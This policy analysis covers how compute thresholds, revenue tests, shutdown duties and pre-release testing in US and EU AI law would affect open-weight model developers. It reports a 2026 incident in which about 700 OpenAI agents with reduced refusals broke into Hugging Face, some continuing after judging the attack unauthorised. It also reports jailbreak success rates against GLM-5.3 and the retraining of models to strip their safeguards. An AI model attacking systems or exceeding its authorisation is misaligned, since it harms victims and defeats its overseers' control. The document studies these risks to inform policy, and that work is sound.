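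The formula can also give the number of training tokens at which a model would cross a threshold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, so K3 would cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ at about 16 trillion tokens. With the same amount of data as K2, it would fall just under, at 9.7 × 10²⁴. But the university trained its smaller models on nearly 24 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably over the threshold. It would need 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

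*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would cross 10²⁵ operations if trained on about 34 trillion tokens. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 15 billion active parameters, which would need 111 trillion tokens to reach the same threshold. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion training tokens, so that model would need 133 billion active parameters. If Nvidia trained one of its Nemotron models on 20 trillion tokens, it would need 83 billion.

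Lower thresholds would reach many more open developers. UberWeb estimates that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, took 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is above the EU's rough guide for calling a model general-purpose, although the duties at that level are light for open-source developers. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have stopped Olmo 3, two of the six K2-Horizon models and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model that took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and runs on a good laptop.

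### Revenue and spending tests

Most American proposals combine the compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft of the Great American AI Act imposed frontier duties only on developers that took in over $50 million a year. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's framework applies starting at $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

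Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI meet all of these financial tests, so one of their models could fall outside the thresholds only if it was trained with too little computation. For Moonshot, the American compute threshold matters more than its finances, because K3's training computation was far below 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's lower compute threshold would probably cover K3 if Moonshot also met one of the financial tests.

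A large research university with a hospital can take in well over $500 million a year, and even a modest one takes in more than $50 million. Tests based on total revenue could therefore treat a university laboratory as a large company if it trained a big enough model. Anthropic's test avoids this by counting only revenue from AI.

Another approach is to add a threshold for training cost. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computation costing at least $100 million. Legislators added the cost condition because critics expected more and more developers to exceed the FLOP threshold as computation got cheaper. Suppose a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in a large training run, and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with just over 10²⁶ FLOP would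 then cost about $140 million, so the bill would have covered it. If prices fell by a third, training the same model would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

On present figures, Ai2, the university and the start-ups with published figures all fall below every American threshold by a factor of at least 20. Moonshot is probably subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties. The American developers most likely to cross 10²⁶ with an open model are companies that can afford auditors.

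### What could move the line

Officials can change the threshold. The June draft would have required CAISI's director to recommend each year, from January 2028, whether to update the main definitions, and California has a similar review. Officials can also change how developers count computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should include failed runs or the computation used to generate synthetic training text. Two states with the same numerical threshold could answer differently, so a model could be covered in only one of them. Developers might also arrange their training to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to inspect that training.

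Several current models already raise these questions. Solar Open 2 took some of its weights from Solar Open 1, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count the older model's training too. About 70 per cent of Motif 3's training data came from Nvidia's published collections. The K2-Horizon team used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pretraining. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating them all with a model that has 100 billion active parameters would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would nearly double the total for the university's flagship but leave it below half the European threshold.

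Training runs are also growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If Moonshot's K3 and K2 were trained on the same amount of data, K3 took more than three times as much computation as K2, which came out a year earlier. If Moonshot repeated that increase every year, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP around mid-2028.

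Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation and so stay below a fixed threshold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 converts computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. If that figure is right, a developer using K3's methods could match K2 with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as Olmo 3 took. Such improvements can also come suddenly. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

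Hassabis's proposal to use benchmark scores would close this gap, but it could also cover developers that fall below compute thresholds. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of how well models use software tools, K2-Horizon's flagship beat one variant of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and came close to another. The flagship used about a fortieth of the compute set by California's threshold. Its main weakness is expert-level scientific reasoning, so a trigger based on tool use might cover the university, while one based on advanced biology might not. For academic developers, the choice of benchmark could matter more than any change to the compute threshold.

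Regulators have also tried a threshold that rises as open models improve. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted every open-weight model, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even above 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commerce Department does not currently enforce the rule, according to Tech Policy Press. The design makes sense if the purpose is to limit the spread of abilities that are still scarce, but it offers no way to check an open model that is itself at the frontier.

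### People who modify a model

If the law treated anyone who modifies a large model as its provider, it could cover a small laboratory that has never trained one. Applied Compute, a start-up that trains AI agents for businesses, has run further training on Kimi K3. If Moonshot trained K3 on 20 trillion tokens, Applied Compute would have to train the whole model on nearly 7 trillion more to become a provider under the European Commission's one-third rule. The K2-Horizon team's last round of supervised fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, a large amount for fine-tuning, but the same round on K3 would take less than 2 per cent of the original computation.

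The American method of adding a modification's compute to that of the original run is much stricter, but it has little effect for now because none of the open models above comes near 10²⁶. That would change if someone published one that did. The June draft's $50 million revenue floor would then have protected hobbyists and small start-ups that fine-tuned that model, but probably not a university group, if regulators counted the whole university's revenue.

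Removing a model's safeguards takes very little training, so the one-third rule, which is based on a share of the original computation, exempts some dangerous modifications along with nearly all the harmless ones. It is still the better way to decide who has a provider's duties, because most people who fine-tune a model could not carry them out.

### What compliance would cost

Public evidence on the price of an audit is thin. One of the few concrete figures is the $400,000 of model credits that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face hack. That was an investigation of one incident and the figure excludes staff time, so it is only a rough guide to what outside scrutiny costs. Under the same assumptions about processors as before, it compares with training costs as follows:

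| Training run | Approximate cost of computation | $400,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | 29% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | 3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | 0.3% |

These shares overstate the burden somewhat, because developers also pay for experiments, staff and failed runs. The K2-Horizon team, for example, published logs of 58 training runs for its six models. Epoch AI also separates final training runs from total research computing when it estimates what companies spend. But the June draft would have required large developers to hire an auditor every six months, which would double the yearly cost.

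An audit on this scale would be a serious expense for a developer like Ai2 and a minor one for anyone training at 10²⁶. The fear that audits would make open research unaffordable is therefore reasonable if a law has no size test, or if its compute threshold is close to 10²⁴, but it is hard to justify for the American laws and bills that require audits only of large companies.

Disclosure is easier for fully open developers than for companies that keep their data secret, which have more to prepare and more to worry about. The K2-Horizon team has already published its data, code and training logs, and it tested its models for safety as both chatbots and agents. Summarizing the training data would take it little extra work.

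Delay may hurt open developers more than fees would. After training the base model for its flagship, the university needed 13.3 days of computing to produce the finished model. If officials extended the White House framework to open models, as they have considered doing, the 30-day review would take more than twice as long as that work.

Smaller developers object mostly to that framework's secrecy. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials presented it. A developer can estimate in a minute where it stands relative to a compute threshold, but outsiders can't do this for the framework. The June order allows officials to classify the benchmarks and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking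 in *The Many Open Questions* which models those were.

Some developers told Nolan that exempting open models might lead customers to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit theirs. Others think the exemption helps companies that are trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Both effects are possible. A hospital or bank might well want evidence of an official review, while a developer selling to other start-ups could gain from releasing a month sooner. Letting open developers volunteer their models for review would resolve most of the developers' complaint, if officials also published the standard.

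### Models from abroad

An American law can require Nvidia to submit a model before publishing it, but it cannot easily require the same of Moonshot, which can post weights from China. The White House framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes a source as saying that "China doesn't care about that." EU law has a wider scope because it applies to anyone who places a model on the European market. Moonshot would have systemic-risk duties if its K3 model is over the threshold, but the Commission would have to enforce them against a company based in China.

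Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on published models, but only at the right chokepoints. For a very large model, one obvious chokepoint is the company that hosts it. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 AI processors, so most businesses will rent access from a cloud provider, and American law can reach the American ones. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* puts Chinese models at 45 to 46 per cent of the business traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and all of that traffic goes through hosts.

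Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests requiring both foreign and domestic models to pass safety tests before entering the American market, a rule that could use this chokepoint. It could keep an untested K3 off American clouds. It would not affect copies that people had already downloaded, which officials admit they cannot realistically remove or block, and it would hardly affect small models that run on a single machine. A well-funded attacker could also rent processors abroad. The rule would therefore govern ordinary business use of the largest foreign models, but the misuse that most worries supporters of testing could continue elsewhere.

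A ban would face the same limits and do more harm. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own computing. Some governments run open models in their own data centres partly to avoid depending on a foreign service. If American developers stopped publishing weights, those governments would probably use Chinese models, which already lead in downloads on Hugging Face, according to Just Security. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China benefits from this adoption by giving away the weights and selling the products and services around them.

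Beijing could itself reduce the supply of open-weight models. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would include open weights, although its October proposal would automatically approve open-source technology.

A rule that applied only at release would therefore restrain American open developers but barely affect their main foreign competitors. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it might restrain a few large American companies and perhaps a well-funded start-up such as Reflection AI, but not Ai2 or a university. Extending the rule to companies that host models would make the competition fairer, but American companies would still do most of the compliance work. Last year the Trump administration considered a version of this, an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they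 guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Under that order, a start-up serving its own version of Moonshot's K3 to customers might have had to insure against flaws in a model it did not build, while Moonshot would have had no new duties.

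## Requirements that released weights cannot meet

A compute threshold determines whether a developer has any duties. A developer that releases its model's weights can meet duties that concern its own work, most of which it does before release. But it may be unable to meet a duty that covers what happens to other people's copies, however harmless the model is.

| Duty | Can an open developer meet it? | Reason |
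|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | It describes work the developer has already done |
| Testing before release | Yes | Nobody outside has the weights yet |
| Incident reports | Yes, for incidents it hears about | It cannot see what happens on private machines |
| Monitoring users | Only on its own service | A downloaded model need not send anything back |
| Withdrawing the model | Only from its own pages and servers | Other people keep their copies and can repost them |
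| Shutting down every copy | No | A copy runs without any connection to the developer |
| Keeping the weights secret | No | Publishing them ends the secrecy |
| Answering for all derivatives | It can pay damages but cannot prevent the harm | Strangers make derivatives without telling it |

A developer that releases its model's weights can meet an incident-reporting deadline as long as the deadline runs from the moment the developer learns of the incident. California's SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours from then, and the federal AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days. But the developer would hear about fewer incidents than a company that runs its model on its own servers, so a regulator who compared the two by their reports might conclude that open models were safer than they are.

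The European Commission's power to demand withdrawal makes sense for an open model only if withdrawal means removal from the developer's own pages and servers. A secrecy requirement has no similar reading that a developer could meet after releasing the weights. California's current law, SB 53, avoids this problem by requiring protection only for unreleased weights. A rule that required developers to secure their weights for as long as anyone used the model would implicitly prohibit open release.

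A developer can test likely modifications before releasing a model's weights, but it cannot inspect thousands of versions made by people it doesn't know. A requirement that developers take responsibility for derivatives is therefore harder to meet if it covers every harmful version than if it covers only those the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

### How SB 1047 changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in February 2024. That version required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined a person to include almost anyone outside government, so on a literal reading a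 developer had to be able to switch off a stranger's copy.

Wiener said that the duty covered only models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The blogger thezvi had read the original wording the same way in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Open developers were not reassured, and the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, objected that companies have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

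The February version exempted a developer from needing a shutdown capability if it certified, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had modified the model. But few developers of a very capable model could honestly certify that. On a literal reading, those who couldn't would have had to keep their models closed.

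Legislators rewrote these clauses twice.

| Version | Copies the shutdown had to cover | Standard of safety | Retraining that ended the original developer's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Those held by "a person" | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | None |
| June 2024 | Those held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, except copies obtained under a standard open licence | Reasonable assurance, which need not be certainty | More than 25 per cent of the original computation |
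| August 2024, as passed | Those the developer controls | Reasonable care | At least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing over $10 million |

The June version, renamed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), exempted models that people had obtained under a licence offered without discretion or separate negotiation. The exception did not mention open models by name, but its wording describes the MIT licence and most other open licences. The version that the California Legislature passed in August was simpler because it limited the shutdown to models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer.

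This fixed the shutdown clause, and the debate then turned to derivative models. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* argued that developers would need "superhuman foresight" to prevent every misuse of a modified model. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, predicted that developers would stop releasing open models in response.

The final text was milder than this suggests. It required reasonable care and did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But it prohibited releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An open developer could not have known how a court would apply this to a model whose safeguards other people could remove. The critics were right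 that this uncertainty would have discouraged some releases, though only of models that cost over $100 million to train. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes a critic who said that no open model then exceeded the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The definition of a derivative also contained an apparent drafting mistake. It included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost *more* than $10 million, which would have left out nearly every fine-tuned copy. Developers would still have had to test for cheaper modifications, because a separate clause required them to assess the risks of any change made after training.

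One part of the bill put a shutdown duty on companies that could carry it out, requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to switch off the machines of any customer using enough computation to train a covered model. This duty would have covered some hosted copies of an open model without making its developer do anything impossible.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown duty.

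### The AI Kill Switch Act and downloaded copies

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran brought the idea to Congress in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates the model, or a system that includes it.
- It offers the model to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism".
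- It earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous calendar year.

The computing used to develop the model must also be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A covered company would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps if it found that a serious incident had occurred.

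The bill contains no clause about copies outside the company's control. Such a clause is usually unnecessary, because a developer that only publishes weights neither hosts the model nor earns much from it. Lieu confirmed in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem", because a company cannot fix a model that other people have already downloaded and changed.

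The text is less clear about a company that publishes a model's weights and also earns $500 million from selling access to it. That company would be covered, but the text does not specify whose copies it would have to shut down under the duty to "shut down such technology". Theφrase most naturally means the company's own service, because an order has to be proportionate and the company would have to notify other operators and users only "to the extent practicable". But Californian legislators needed two amendments to settle the same point, and adding "controlled by the covered entity" would settle it here.

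A cloud provider that earned enough from hosting someone else's open model could also be covered, but it could easily comply by turning the model off on its own servers. Neither case is likely to arise soon. At the computing prices used earlier, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, several times what the final training run of Moonshot's K3 probably took.

The bill exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A university that published its weights under the MIT licence could not safely rely on this exemption, because the licence allows commercial use. However, its revenue would be far below the bill's threshold anyway.

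These limits could change without another vote in Congress. The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and models within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would have to consider, among other things, how developers make weights available. Lieu has not ruled out including open models in the bill's "alert system" later. Open developers could meet a duty to report incidents, but they cannot shut down published copies of their models. If the department extended the shutdown duty to those copies, a developer could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

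The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, wants it passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Testing what others could make of a model

Developers can meet a duty to test before release, but an open model may not be able to pass. Anyone with a model's weights can train away its safeguards, so a test of the published version can be badly misleading. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but it scored above human experts after OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous it could get.

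*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI carried out this retraining before it released gpt-oss. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using the company's own training methods to make one version of the model as capable as they could in biology and another as capable as they could in cybersecurity.

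They compared these versions with an absolute standard, OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful extra help to create a known biological threat. They also assessed marginal risk by comparing the versions with models that people could already use.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model with web browsing. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity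 even after this retraining, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The evidence on marginal risk was weaker but supported the same conclusion. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, so their comparison probably overstated the advance gpt-oss made.

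The study is good evidence that a developer can test an open model seriously and still release it. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result could soon be out of date. In August 2025, the study placed the best models well below High in cybersecurity, eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The gpt-oss weights will also still be available when people have better training methods than OpenAI had in 2025.

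Cost would be a problem for smaller developers. Training Ai2's Olmo 3 took roughly $1.5 million of computation by the earlier estimate. Imitating an attacker with a seven-figure budget could cost Ai2 as much as training the model did. A law requiring this kind of test would need to exempt weaker models or have a government institute run the test.

If testers assume that someone hostile will modify an open model and remove its safeguards, the model can pass only if it lacks the dangerous ability. OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and released it, relying on safeguards that the company controlled. It could not have defended an open release that way.

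### Leaving the knowledge out

A model could lack one dangerous ability and still be good at everything else if its developer kept the relevant material out of its training data. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss by roughly halving several biology datasets. The reduction made no clear difference, as gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without it.

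O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data much more aggressively in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full data and the others on filtered versions.

1. A program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90 per cent of the total.
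2. The strictest filter removed all the remaining documents, 8.42 per cent of the main dataset and 9.36 per cent of a smaller one used at the end of training.
3. In a milder version, a small classifier model reread the flagged documents in the second dataset and put the harmless ones back, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96 per cent.

Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The whole job ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost roughly $6,000 at the prices used earlier.

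The team measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They still lacked the missing knowledge after the team trained them on it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement at more than tenfold.

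This is the best result so far for an open model, but it would not pass a strict test. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with the question, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard helped with that, but none of the team's defences withstood an attack that combined further training with information supplied this way.

The experiment was also small. Training each model took about a fiftieth of the computation used for Olmo 3, and larger models may be better at inferring what the filter removed. The longest attack would have cost under $20 in processor time, so the experiment cannot show how well a filtered model would resist the million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's study.

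Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model. Finding flaws in software is much harder to separate from writing it, and a model that had seen no code would be of little use to programmers.

Modular training might be more flexible. The developer would train the model so that knowledge of a sensitive subject is confined to a separate part of the network, then remove that part before publishing the weights. It could still offer the complete model to vetted biologists through its own service. In July, Anthropic called its recent modular training research with AE Studio, an AI company, potentially promising for open-weight safety, but gave no results. Regulators should not yet count on either method for a frontier model. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues still described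 managing open-weight risks as a list of unsolved technical problems.

### Which rules amount to a ban

A rule bans open release if it requires the developer to shut down every copy, monitor every user or keep the weights secret for as long as the model is in use. The ban covers every model subject to the rule, even those that would pass every safety test. Limiting these duties to what the developer controls, as California eventually did, removes the ban but leaves downloaded copies outside the rule. Legislators worried about those copies have to act before release or regulate the companies that host large models.

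Making developers liable for every derivative of their models would in effect ban release by those who could not afford the risk. Nvidia might accept the liability or insure against it, but Ai2 probably could not. A requirement to take reasonable care would be much easier to meet, especially if a regulator published the modifications developers should test for, because developers would then know when they had done enough.

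The effect of a capability test depends on its pass mark. If developers must rule out any possibility of danger, as in the first version of SB 1047, hardly any very capable open model could pass. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold, would allow most of today's open models. But it would block more of the best open models each year as they improved, unless filtering or a similar method kept them below the limit.

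A marginal-risk limit would loosen over time, and one careless release, perhaps by a company abroad, would lower the standard for everyone. For a danger as serious as biological weapons, a fixed limit is the better choice, even though it would eventually keep some open models from being published. For lesser harms, where one more similar model changes little, a marginal-risk limit would avoid blocking releases needlessly.

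## Whether open models make AI safer

Rules that limit open releases treat them mainly as a source of danger. The signatories of Microsoft's July letter say that openness also makes AI safer. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei thought the opposite "at least as likely". The evidence favours openness for research and is mixed for defence. The effect on misuse depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones and on the kind of attack.

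### How much research needs the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviews papers that name one of eight families of open models, including Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen, in the title or abstract. It covers up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family. Of roughly 550 papers from 2019 to 2024, 258 used a model in a way that required access to its weights.

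| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining internals | 27% | To a very limited extent |
| Compressing a model | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Further general training | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Benchmarking hardware | 1% | No |

Many papers used a model in several ways. The team also reviewed about 200 papers that named closed models. In those papers, researchers almost always just prompted the model, typing in text and studying what came back. Prompting is enough for much safety work, including tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

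Miller and colleagues give no separate figure for safety research. The closest figure is the 27 per cent of papers (about 70) that examined a model's internals, as interpretability researchers do. Safety researchers also fine-tune models, but many of the fine-tuning papers had other aims, such as making a model better at chemistry. The sample includes only papers that named a model prominently, so it cannot show what share of all AI research needs access to model weights.

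More recent figures count only mentions of models, not their use. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) covers 277,735 AI papers up to August 2026. In the last quarter of that period, 1.92 per cent of papers named Llama in the title or abstract and 1.30 per cent named Qwen, which hardly any papers had named in late 2022. If mentions roughly follow use, researchers increasingly depend on Qwen's Chinese developer.

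*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, illustrates what access to weights makes possible. The researchers looked for the internal source of traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They ran open Qwen and Llama models with instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait, recorded the models' intermediate values in each case, and took the average difference. Adding this difference while a model was answering strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. The researchers could also use the difference to identify, before training, examples likely to make a model worse.

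A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found an internal pattern that accompanied this behaviour in an open Qwen model. Removing the pattern suppressed the behaviour, even in versions of the model that they had trained on different bad examples.

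Someone with access only to a closed model's interface could have seen the bad answers in both cases. Researchers first reported the second problem partly from experiments on GPT-4o, a closed model that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. But finding the remedy required recording the model's intermediate values and removing a pattern from them, which would not have been possible through the interface. O'Brien and colleagues also needed weights to test filtered training data, because a provider would be unlikely to let customers train dangerous biology back into its model.

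This evidence is good, but it mostly supports the openness of small models. Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' sample had 7 to 70 billion parameters and could run on a single processor or a small cluster. A rule that restricted only the most capable open models would leave nearly all of this work unaffected. It would hinder research into problems that appear only in frontier models, but few universities have the hardware for that anyway.

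### Many eyes on weights

Supporters of open models also expect many outsiders to find and fix faults, as they do in open-source software. Someone who finds a faulty line of code can propose a correction, known as a pull request. If the project's maintainers accept it, every later version includes it. Nobel and colleagues cite Intel and AMD, which regularly contribute code to the Linux operating system so that it works well with their chips.

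Outsiders can find faults in a model's weights by experiment, but they cannot fix them by correcting a faulty line, as they could in source code. They can retrain their own copy instead, though the developer cannot safely merge that change into the original because nobody can predict what else it would affect. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which small edits to one layer of a model led to harmful answers on subjects as far apart as biotechnology and finance. Outsiders also have to redo their corrections when the developer publishes a new version.

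Tracing a fault to its cause usually requires the training data as well. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Outsiders are much better at finding faults than at fixing them. Irregular, a security company, ran its own copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. CAISI, Anthropic and Epoch AI all tested GLM-5.3 after the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) released it in summer 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic has an interest in this result because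 it competes with Z.ai, but anyone who doubts it can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on that model.

Z.ai could release a better-protected version, but attackers would have good reason to keep using the old one. Outside scrutiny of open weights therefore helps warn potential victims and improve the next model, but it cannot fix copies already in circulation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

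Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July 2026, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack log with closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials it contained, inside the company.

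On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when OpenAI made contact.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the attack came mainly from an internal research model that the company had never meant to release. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the attack on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. An independent review by METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

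The case shows that a closed model's filters can lock out a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open model can do the analysis instead. It is weaker evidence that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis but does not name the model that raised the first alarm. The company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before they need it.

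OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, so a closed model may be able to do this work next time. Figures on how often closed models refuse genuine defenders, and how quickly such programmes admit them, would be more useful than one dramatic case, but neither company has published them.

The attack complicates the case for both closed and open models. Closed models carried it out, so keeping the weights secret did not contain the danger. But OpenAI had reduced those models' refusals for the test, which anyone can do to an open model, and the company expects open models to "soon reach comparable capabilities". The investigation also depended on the agents' private reasoning, which the public never sees. OpenAI read it and found that some agents had identified the attack as probably unauthorised before continuing. The research groups METR and Redwood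 Research could investigate an unreleased model only because OpenAI agreed.

Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has its own AI engineers and processors. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence against one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

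### Attackers and defenders with the same model

GLM-5.2 was useful to both defenders and attackers from the start. In June, the security firm Graphistry said the model was the first open-weight one it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier security work. The same month, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's limits, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

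The largest defensive gains on record came from a closed model. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. One beneficiary, the Firefox browser, is open source. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how much the model, together with better techniques for directing it, changed the search for flaws in the browser within a few months.

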